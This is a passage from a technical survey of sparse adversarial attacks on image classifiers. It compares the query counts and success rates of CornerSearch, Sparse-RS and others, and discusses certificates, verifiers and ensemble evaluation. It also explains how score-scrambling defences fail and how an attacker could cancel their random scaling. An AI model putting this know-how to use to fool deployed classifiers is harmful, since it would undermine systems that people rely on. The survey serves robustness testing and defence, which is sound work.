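|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocSearchAdv | scores | 91.4% | not reported | 97.3% | not reported |
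| Pointwise, best of ten | labels | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | white-box | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| JSMA | white-box | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

CornerSearch has the lowest median on both datasets, and Croce and Hein conclude that it outperforms all existing l0 attacks. But its median is only one pixel lower than that of Pointwise, which uses only labels. Pointwise even has a slightly lower mean on MNIST, though it failed on more images. If those images were the hard ones, leaving them out lowers its mean.

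The much larger lead over the white-box attacks shows how badly those attacks handled this problem. It doesn't show that scores are more useful than gradients. SparseFool, for instance, minimises the total size of the changes to all channel values, and a small total doesn't guarantee that few pixels change. (LocSearchAdv's figures, as before, come from its own paper.)

Croce and Hein attacked 89 correctly classified images from the nine-class version of ImageNet. SparseFool succeeded on all of them, with a median of 101 pixels changed. CornerSearch, which could change up to 1,000 pixels, succeeded on 93% with a median of 50. When each attack could change at most 100 pixels, CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0% of the images, SparseFool on 49.4% and the gradient attack PGD₀ on 39.3%.

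### Pixels that CornerSearch never combines

CornerSearch combines only the top-ranked changes, so it will probably miss B and C if neither has an effect alone. If their ranks on a CIFAR-10 image are random, the chance that both are in the top 100 is about 1 in 6,800.

Raising N would let CornerSearch combine more changes, but the same 1,000 candidates would then cover a smaller share of the possible combinations. The top 100 changes form 4,950 pairs, and the top 1,000 form about 500,000. CornerSearch therefore works best when the changes that are effective together also help at least a little on their own.

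### How Sparse-RS swaps pixels

Croce and colleagues designed Sparse-RS to avoid the initial scan altogether. The attacker sets the number of changed pixels, k, before the attack begins.

1. Pick k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Choose some of the changed pixels at random and restore them. Change the same number of other pixels, again to random extreme colours.
3. Query the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
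4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The loss is the margin for an untargeted attack and the negative logarithm of the target class's probability for a targeted one. Each swap takes one query, regardless of image size.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as it runs, so that it explores widely at first and makes smaller corrections later. The table shows the schedule for untargeted ImageNet attacks with a limit of 10,000 queries. The attack rounds these numbers to whole pixels and always swaps at least one.

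| Starting at query | Share of changed pixels swapped | Pixels, k = 50 | Pixels, k = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 7.5% | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| 200 | 6% | 3 | 9 |
| 500 | 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.75% | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 3% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 6,000 | 2% | 1 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 1.5% | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Croce and colleagues also tried keeping the share of swapped pixels constant. Small constant swaps succeeded about as often but needed more queries, and very large ones failed more often. A large swap is useful while most of the chosen pixels are still poor, but later it is likely to throw out a pixel that matters.

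### Sparse-RS results on ImageNet

The next table gives the results for two ordinary ImageNet networks. Untargeted attacks were limited to 10,000 queries and targeted ones to 100,000. The query figures include failed attacks.

| Attack | Network | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | VGG-16 | 97.6% | 737 | 88 |
| Untargeted, 50 pixels | ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 150 |
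| Untargeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 100% | 171 | 25 |
| Untargeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 100% | 359 | 49 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | VGG-16 | 98.2% | 9,895 | 4,914 |
| Targeted, 150 pixels | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 14,470 | 6,960 |

All these averages are far below the number of queries a single greedy scan needs. With 150 pixels, half of the untargeted attacks on VGG-16 finished within 25 queries, so a random start was often already close to fooling the network.

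CornerSearch did worse than Sparse-RS despite using far more queries. With 50 pixels and 600,000 queries per image, CornerSearch raised the error rate of VGG-16 to 82.0% and that of ResNet-50 to 72.0%. Sparse-RS raised them to 98.2% and 95.8% with at most 10,000 queries per image. These error rates include images that the networks had already misclassified. Croce and colleagues tested CornerSearch on only 100 images because it was so slow. In the targeted test, CornerSearch succeeded on at most 3% of images.

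The comparison puts CornerSearch at a disadvantage because it is designed to find the smallest set of pixels, not any set within a limit. With 1,000 classes, it also had only 200 candidates per class. But the targeted result suggests a more basic problem, which is that when an attack needs about 150 pixels, the effect of each one on the clean image may not predict well which of them will work together. Sparse-RS instead tests every swap with all the other changes in place.

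Sparse-RS also beat the white-box attacks in most of these tests. But when Croce and colleagues limited the targeted attack to 150 channel values instead of 150 pixels, the gradient attack PDPGD succeeded against ResNet-50 on 94.2% of images, compared with 80.0% for Sparse-RS.

### When no single swap helps

Swapping pixels can correct an early choice only if some swap lowers the loss immediately. In the earlier example, the clean margin is 10, A lowers it by 4, and P and Q lower it by 3.5 each. B or C alone lowers it by 3, but together they lower it by 11. Suppose Sparse-RS may change two pixels and has reached A and P, with a margin of 2.5. Replacing P with B or C would raise the margin to 3, and replacing A with either would raise it to 3.5, so the attack rejects all these swaps. To reach B and C, it would have to replace both pixels at once, but with k = 2 it always swaps one at a time.

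Whether the attack gets stuck depends on chance. If it starts from two pixels that have no effect, and each of the five useful pixels has one colour to try, it finds B and C in about 24% of runs and otherwise gets stuck. Ten independent runs would all miss the pair about 6% of the time.

A larger k makes this example easy, because changing A, P and Q together flips the label. Sparse-RS often avoids getting stuck in this way, by changing more pixels than necessary. But it doesn't look for the smallest set that works. It stops as soon as the label flips, and by then nearly all of the k pixels normally differ from the original. An attacker who wants to change fewer pixels could run the attack again with a smaller k, or try restoring each pixel once, which takes 50 queries when k is 50.

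Pairs of pixels that have no effect separately are still hard to find. If B and C do nothing alone, swapping B in for another useless pixel leaves the margin unchanged, so Sparse-RS, which keeps a swap only if the loss falls, rejects it. To find the pair, it has to swap in both pixels at once or start with both. With k = 50 on a CIFAR-10 image, the random start includes both locations 0.23% of the time, and the pixels must also have the right colours.

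### How many swaps does it take?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) gives a formula for a simple case in which pixels don't interact. An image has N pixels, γ of which are helpful, and each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack changes k pixels at a time and succeeds once r of them are helpful.

Suppose j of the changed pixels are already helpful. A random swap improves the attack if it removes one of the k − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the γ − j helpful ones that are still unchanged. The probability of this is

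$$\frac{k-j}{k}\cdot\frac{\gamma-j}{N-k}.$$

The average wait for an improvement is one divided by this probability. Starting with no helpful pixels, the expected number of swaps is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau]=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\frac{k(N-k)}{(k-j)(\gamma-j)}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with 50 helpful pixels, where the attack may change 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful, this gives about 300 swaps. An attack that chose its pixels just as blindly but kept every new set would need about 70 million tries. Nearly all of this difference comes from rejecting swaps that don't help.

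The formula also shows that a looser limit on changed pixels reduces the expected number of swaps. If the attack may change only ten pixels, and so needs all of them to be helpful, that number rises from 300 to about 690. The last step alone takes about 250 swaps, because a single swap has to remove the one useless pixel and add one of the 41 remaining helpful ones.

The model assumes that each new pixel gets the best possible colour. If only one of the eight extreme colours helps, each improvement takes eight times as many swaps, so the 300 swaps become 2,400, which is still less than a third of a full scan.

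Croce and colleagues had already derived the same sum for Sparse-RS attacking a linear classifier whose inputs are either on or off. It gives the number of queries that single swaps need to find k inputs that are all among the m best. With 150,528 inputs and k = 150, finding the best 150 takes about 37 million queries, far more than the 150,528 needed to measure every input once. Finding 150 that are all in the top 10% takes about 8,400 queries. So swapping is a poor way to find the single best set, but it saves queries when many different sets are good enough.

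### Learning from earlier swaps and shrinking the set

Sparse-RS chooses new pixels at random throughout, without using what earlier swaps revealed about each location. For the same score-based problem, *BruSLeAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) instead uses BruSLe, the Bayesian search compared with GreedyPixel earlier. Vo and colleagues report that it outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries, and they also tested it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service. In July 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still treated it as the strongest sparse score-based attack and used it to test defences.

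*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) describes an attack that tries to reduce the number of changed pixels during the search. The attack keeps two candidate images, mixes their changed pixels, and then makes random swaps much like those of Sparse-RS. When it adds a pixel, it leaves each colour channel unchanged with 30% probability. A new pixel therefore keeps all three of its original values 2.7% of the time, which shrinks the set of changed pixels.

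The attack compares candidates by a rule with three parts:

- An image that fools the network beats one that doesn't.
- If neither fools it, the lower loss wins.
- If both fool it, the smaller Euclidean distance from the original wins.

So the search continues after the label flips. It can prune by replacing a changed pixel with one that stays at its original colour. It can also bring in a different pixel that makes the remaining changes smaller, which a pruning attack like Pointwise can't do.

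The set of changed pixels shrank only moderately. Williams and Li tested two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 24 pixels and 1,000 queries. Their untargeted attack succeeded on 84.4% and 76.9% of images and changed about 15 pixels on average. (The table's caption labels these results as targeted, but the accompanying text suggests they are untargeted.) A version of Sparse-RS with the same comparison rule had almost the same success rates and changed about 21 pixels. On ImageNet, with a limit of 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, their attack changed an average of 113 pixels for MobileNet and 131 for ResNet-50, compared with 135 and 134 for the adapted Sparse-RS.

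The cause of the advantage is unclear. Williams and Li found that mixing the two candidates did not affect the results, and the adapted Sparse-RS also allowed unchanged channels, so the remaining possible explanations are the swap settings and the second candidate itself. The modest reduction is easier to explain. Only one new pixel in 37 keeps its original colour completely, so the attack rarely proposes a smaller set.

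### What gradients reveal about swapping

The November 2026 paper also introduces an attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, it swaps pixels and rejects swaps that don't lower the loss, but it uses gradients to propose the swaps. GRS is therefore a white-box attack and can't replace Sparse-RS when the attacker has only scores. Its experiments are still useful here because they measure what happens when a search adds, removes or swaps a pixel.

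In the test described earlier, the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of adding one pixel and removing the other. This supports the simple model behind the 300-swap estimate. But each swap pairs an addition with a removal, so the test gives little evidence about whether two additions might help each other, as B and C do.

How well the gradient predicted these effects varied a great deal. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted and true effects of adding and removing single pixels, measured in searches paused before step 1,000. A negative value means the gradient tended to rank the pixels in reverse order.

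| Networks | Adding a pixel | Removing a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four trained to resist small changes | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, nine trained to resist small changes | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, two trained to resist sparse attacks | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |

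On ImageNet, gradients were much better at identifying which changed pixels the attack could drop than which new ones to add. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed, and for the two networks trained against sparse attacks, the gradient's rankings were misleading for both removing and adding pixels. GRS therefore follows the gradient's ranking closely when it removes pixels and only loosely when it adds them.

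A score-based attacker could get an even better ranking for removals by restoring each changed pixel once and reading the scores, but with 50 changed pixels this takes 50 queries and probably isn't worthwhile. The paper's measurements on the three ImageNet ResNet-type networks trained to resist small changes imply that about one random single-pixel swap in seven improves the attack, if the new pixel gets the colour that the gradient suggests. Fifty random swaps would therefore yield roughly seven improvements before the attacker had even used the ranking. With random colours the rate would be somewhat lower.

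The most important part of GRS was its rule for deciding which swaps to accept, which needs no gradients. When the attack accepted every swap instead, its failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points, depending on the network. In an earlier version of the attack, choosing colours at random instead of using the gradient raised the failure rate by at most 2.5 points on the five CIFAR-10 tests.

### How much does Sparse-RS still miss?

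GRS and the other white-box attacks in the same paper can reveal images on which Sparse-RS failed even though a solution existed. The table gives the share of ImageNet images that each network still classified correctly when the attack could change 50 pixels. Every attack ran for 10,000 steps, and a step of GRS takes about three times as much computation as a query. The last column counts only images that the network classified correctly under all four of Sparse-RS, GRS and two versions of sPGD, another gradient attack. The two Salman networks, the Wong network and the transformer XCiT come from earlier work on training networks to resist attacks.

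| Network | Sparse-RS | GRS | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| XCiT | 40.3% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

Sparse-RS missed a solution for at least 3% of the images on the first four networks and at least 17% on XCiT. These are lower bounds because all four attacks may have failed on some images whose classification could be changed with 50 pixels.

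Some of these failures may come from local optima like the one in the example with A and P, and others from a search that was still improving when the queries ran out. In either case, the results for XCiT suggest that the search was the main obstacle. When the limit rose from 50 to 100 pixels, the share of images that survived GRS fell from 26.4% to 14.5%, but the share that survived Sparse-RS only fell from 40.3% to 34.0%. The extra pixels made many more images vulnerable, but random swaps found the right changes for only some of them.

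## How far can a robustness figure from these attacks be trusted?

Researchers use sparse attacks to measure how robust a network is. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack that may change up to k pixels. An attack that stalls makes this figure too high, because an image counts as robust whenever the attack fails, even if changing some set of k pixels would have made the network misclassify it.

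Write r(x) for the size of the smallest changed set that flips the label of image x. An attack that flips the label with a pixels proves only that r(x) is at most a. A bound from below requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change to c pixels or fewer can flip the label. Together they give

$$c < r(x) \le a.$$

The same holds for a whole test set:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy after the attack}.$$

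Running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if all of them fail can lower the measured robustness but never raise it.

### How much the choice of attack matters

Croce and Hein measured this on networks trained to classify adversarial examples correctly (adversarial training). The table shows robust accuracy on 500 test images, with at most 10 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and 15 on MNIST. Pointwise and CornerSearch are black-box attacks, while SparseFool and PGD₀ use gradients.

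| Dataset | What the network trained against | Pointwise | SparseFool | PGD₀ | CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 15.2% | 57.0% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | small changes to every pixel | 28.6% | 57.6% | 22.6% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | changes of small Euclidean size | 37.6% | 60.6% | 25.4% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | l0 attacks | 64.2% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | barely visible sparse changes | 41.6% | 54.4% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
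| MNIST | nothing | 25.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| MNIST | small changes to every pixel | 1.6% | 96.0% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | changes of small Euclidean size | 73.0% | 85.0% | 34.0% | 55.4% |
| MNIST | l0 attacks | 55.8% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 39.8% |
| MNIST | barely visible sparse changes | 19.4% | 26.8% | 9.4% | 15.4% |

Pointwise overstates the robustness of the l0-trained CIFAR-10 network by at least 18 percentage points, an even larger error than on the ordinary network. It can also rank defences in the wrong order. Pointwise gives a robustness of 41.6% for training against barely visible sparse changes and 37.6% for training against changes of small Euclidean size, whereas CornerSearch gives 5.6% and 13.8%.

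White-box access doesn't prevent such errors. On the MNIST network that trained against small changes to every pixel, SparseFool left 480 of the 500 images correctly classified and Pointwise left eight. So for at least 472 images, changing 15 pixels or fewer was enough, but SparseFool failed to find such a change. This is probably because training made the network insensitive to changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so its gradients near the original image are a poor guide to what happens when a black pixel turns white. Researchers call this gradient masking, where a network looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist.

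Pointwise makes the full change and checks the predicted label, so misleading gradients can't affect it. This makes a gradient-free attack a useful check even for a tester who has the network's weights. Suya and colleagues add that such attacks work on models without gradients.

Gradient-free attacks are not always stronger, though. The gradient-based PGD₀ did best on three of the five MNIST networks. It did worst on the l0-trained one, where it left 74.6% of images correctly classified, compared with 39.8% for CornerSearch. Croce and Hein had used PGD₀ to train that network, so it had probably learned to resist PGD₀ better than sparse changes in general.

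### How randomised ablation bounds robustness from below

Levine and Feizi's voting classifier gets its certificate from a method they call randomised ablation. Suppose the image has d pixels and each vote uses s random ones. If an attacker changes ρ pixels, a vote can change only if at least one of those ρ pixels is among the s visible ones. The share of votes for any class can therefore move by at most

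$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-\rho}{s}}{\binom{d}{s}}.$$

Δ is the probability that the visible pixels include at least one changed pixel. If a class has a share p of the votes and p − Δ is above one half, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 45 of them visible, eight changed pixels give Δ = 0.378, so the winning class needs more than 87.8% of the votes. Computing the true share would require a vote for every possible selection of pixels, so Levine and Feizi use a cautious estimate from a random sample of votes.

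They tested the classifier with Pointwise because a count of votes has no useful gradient, and because Foolbox's implementation allowed a direct comparison with the results of Schott and colleagues. This test left the gap between a median certificate of eight pixels and a median attack of 31.

The formula suggests that the certificate accounts for much of this gap. With 45 visible pixels, Δ passes one half at 12 changed pixels, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 11. The proof assumes that every vote that includes a changed pixel goes against the true class. An attacker will rarely manage this, since one altered pixel among 45 often leaves the answer unchanged. Pointwise may also have stalled, but the two bounds aren't enough to tell how much that added to the gap.

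The figure of 31 also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close, and Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success. Making the classifier output a wrong label may require changing more pixels.

Showing fewer pixels per vote raises the limit on what the certificate can cover but lowers the classifier's accuracy. With five visible pixels, accuracy on MNIST is 32%. Even with few visible pixels, certificates for larger changes are rare. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the method to changes of up to 25 pixels. On MNIST, it certified 7.6% of images with five visible pixels and none with 25 or more. On CIFAR-10, it certified 13.3% with 25 visible pixels and none with 50 or more.

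Accuracy drops more on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate was seven pixels. Two settings reached it, and the more accurate one classified 78.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.0% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet, the best median certificate was 16 pixels, with an accuracy of 61.0%, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary network.

### What certificates can prove in 2026

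A later paper, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023), reports stronger and larger guarantees than randomised ablation gives, using another special-purpose classifier. The pixels are divided into non-overlapping groups and a separate model is trained on each group, so a changed pixel can affect only one model's vote.

In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) certify robustness without voting. Their classifier represents each class by a collection of boxes, each of which sets a permitted range of values for every pixel. Boxes suit sparse attacks because the number of pixels outside a box's ranges is the number an attacker must change to move the image into that box. Pal and colleagues report better certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28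 grey pictures of clothing.

A certificate for a special classifier doesn't show whether an attack stalled on an ordinary network. To find out, a tester needs a verifier, a program that analyses the network itself. Verifiers typically replace the network with a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin, then calculate how far an attacker could lower that function.

Suppose the linear function equals 9 on the clean image, and changing each of five pixels can lower it by at most 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 respectively. An attacker who may change two pixels can lower it to 9 − 5 − 3 = 1 at most, which is above zero, so the label can't change. A cruder calculation that lets all five pixels change gives −4, which can't rule out a label change. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) adds the exact calculation to an earlier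 verifier, CoVerD, making it 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

With five pixels and 30 minutes per image, FocusBranch, the November 2026 verifier by Deng and colleagues, proved robustness in 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's improved version of CoVerD and 100 for the original. Part of the gain comes from batching, which the improved CoVerD can't do.

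Those 740 cases also show how well σ-zero did, the white-box attack that *RLGPA* used for comparison. Before verification, Deng and colleagues ran σ-zero and dropped every image that it could flip within the limit. The remaining images give the upper bound on robust accuracy, and the proofs give the lower bound. The table shows both for three of the networks, each tested on 100 images.

| Network | Correct before attack | Pixel limit | Correct after σ-zero | Proved robust |
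|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 100 | 5 | 57 | 52 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 100 | 6 | 46 | 29 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 94 | 5 | 67 | 67 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 94 | 6 | 62 | 55 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 5 | 54 | 32 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 86 | 6 | 47 | 4 |

For the convolutional MNIST network, the bounds meet at five pixels, so its robust accuracy is exactly 67% on these images. For the Fashion-MNIST network at six pixels, robust accuracy could be from 4% to 47%.

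Across the 11 networks that Deng and colleagues tested at five pixels, σ-zero missed a solution in at most 99 of 740 cases, or 13%. At four pixels, it missed at most ten of 849. So on small networks with small pixel limits, a good gradient attack rarely fails when a solution exists. At six pixels, the verifier completed the proof in only 57% of cases, so the comparison is much less informative.

Colour images are even harder to verify. The only CIFAR-10 test used a network with 4,852 neurons, ten images and a limit of three changed pixels. Five of the images were candidates for a proof, and FocusBranch verified four. For an ordinary ImageNet network and a limit of 50 pixels, testers still have to rely on attacks.

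### Why sparse-AutoAttack includes a black-box attack

*Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) combines three attacks into an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 iterations and receives only the images that the previous ones failed to make the model misclassify. The ensemble starts with two versions of sparse-PGD (sPGD), a white-box attack, and finishes with Sparse-RS, the black-box attack that swaps pixels at random.

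Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a colour and an importance score, updates both using gradients, and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. One version updates the colours of only the currently changed pixels, while the other also updates the colours of pixels it might change later.

A small update to the scores often leaves the same k pixels ranked highest, so this attack can get stuck too. If the selection stays the same for three iterations without success, the attack draws new random scores. On one CIFAR-10 network, adding these restarts lowered robust accuracy from 33.9% to 18.1%.

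The next table shows why the ensemble needs both kinds of attack. The sPGD column gives the result of whichever version did better on each network. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class version of ImageNet.

| Network | Pixel limit | Sparse-RS | sPGD | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every pixel | 20 | 6.1% | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of small total size | 20 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.9% |
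| CIFAR-10, trained with sPGD | 20 | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet-100, trained against changes of small total size | 200 | 50.2% | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| ImageNet-100, trained with sPGD | 200 | 61.4% | 77.8% | 61.2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary training | 600 | 18.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Without Sparse-RS, the CIFAR-10 network trained with sPGD would have looked about 20 points more robust. Zhong and colleagues attribute such gaps to gradient masking. The limit on changed pixels makes the problem worse, because the attack has to cut its changes back to k pixels after each gradient step, and the remaining change may point in quite a different direction from the gradient.

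Leaving out the white-box attacks would be just as misleading for other networks. For the ImageNet-100 network trained against changes of small total size, using Sparse-RS alone overstates robust accuracy by almost 34 points. Random swaps have far more locations to search on ImageNet-100, and Sparse-RS was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 iterations.

Given these tests, the 46.0% robust accuracy that Croce and Hein reported for their l0-trained CIFAR-10 network is probably too high as well. Zhong and colleagues trained a network with PGD₀ using the same settings. When attacks could change up to 20 pixels, its robust accuracy was 56.0% under PGD₀, 16.5% under CornerSearch and 2.4% under the whole ensemble. Croce and Hein's limit was ten pixels, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

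Sparse-AutoAttack has since become a tool for comparing defences. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) used it on five networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, with at most ten pixels changed per image. On four of them, Sparse-RS alone gave a robust accuracy within 0.3 percentage points of the full ensemble's. On the fifth, which was trained with a faster method, Sparse-RS gave 54.3% and the ensemble gave 52.2%.

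Growing and pruning attacks still have two advantages over the ensemble. One run of Pointwise or CornerSearch gives a number of changed pixels for each image, which is enough to calculate robust accuracy at many pixel limits, whereas the ensemble has to run again for each limit. The ensemble also needs the network's gradients, which an outside tester of a commercial service doesn't have.

### Defences that scramble the scores

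A defence can make score-based attacks fail without making the classifier any harder to fool. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the class scores by the same random positive factor, drawn anew for each query. The highest score stays highest, so the label never changes. The margin keeps its sign, but its size becomes unreliable.

Suppose the factor lies between 0.5 and 1,000. An image with a true margin of 4 gets a factor of 1, so the attack records a margin of 4. If the attack then finds a better image with a true margin of 2, it will accept it only if the new factor is below 2, which happens about 0.15% of the time. A search that stores its best result can therefore get stuck after one unusually small factor. A growing attack that ranks pixels by separate queries would have a similar problem, because the differences between the factors would be much larger than the differences between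 the pixels.

*Random Logit Scaling* tests the defence with BruSLe, the Bayesian sparse attack, and a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives BruSLe's success rates.

| Range of the factor | CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | CIFAR-10, 30 pixels | ImageNet, 100 pixels | ImageNet, 300 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to 10 | 83.1% | 94.1% | 46.8% | 73.4% |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 54.1% | 79.4% | 37.3% | 60.8% |

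With the defence, successful attacks on ImageNet with 100 pixels and the wider range took 113 queries on average, compared with 425 without it. This is consistent with a search either succeeding early or getting stuck.

An attacker can send the same image many times and average the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* tested this using the narrower range of scaling factors and Square, an attack that may change the whole image. The attack's success rate rose from about 40% without averaging to 74% with 100 queries per image. Even then, the average scaling factor varies by about 5%, which can hide the effect of changing a single pixel.

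An attacker who sees at least three scores should be able to get round the defence with far fewer queries by minimising the true class's lead divided by the gap between the first and third scores. Dividing would cancel the random factor that multiplies every score, so the attack would need only one query per image. For example, scores of 6, 4 and 1 give a ratio of 2/5 = 0.4. Multiplying them by 3 gives 18, 12 and 3, and the ratio is still 6/15 = 0.4.

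Distorting the scores by a fixed rule also has weaknesses. An earlier defence, AAA, reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves, which trap a search in false low points. *Random Logit Scaling* describes a version of Square that reverses direction after ten failed iterations. On CIFAR-10, this change raised Square's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

Randomly scaling the logits doesn't change the predicted label, so the label-only pruning attacks Pointwise, SparseEvo and RLGPA get the same answers with the defence as without it. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that its defence doesn't stop decision-based attacks. Defences that add noise to the image, however, can change the label and so mislead a pruning attack.

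The random scaling defence leaves every label unchanged, so it doesn't affect the smallest set of pixels that must be changed to flip an image's label. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, BruSLe flipped the labels of 99.1% of the correctly classified images within a ten-pixel limit, so at most 0.9% of them can be robust at that limit. This bound still holds with the defence on, but a tester using only BruSLe would then conclude that 46% were robust.
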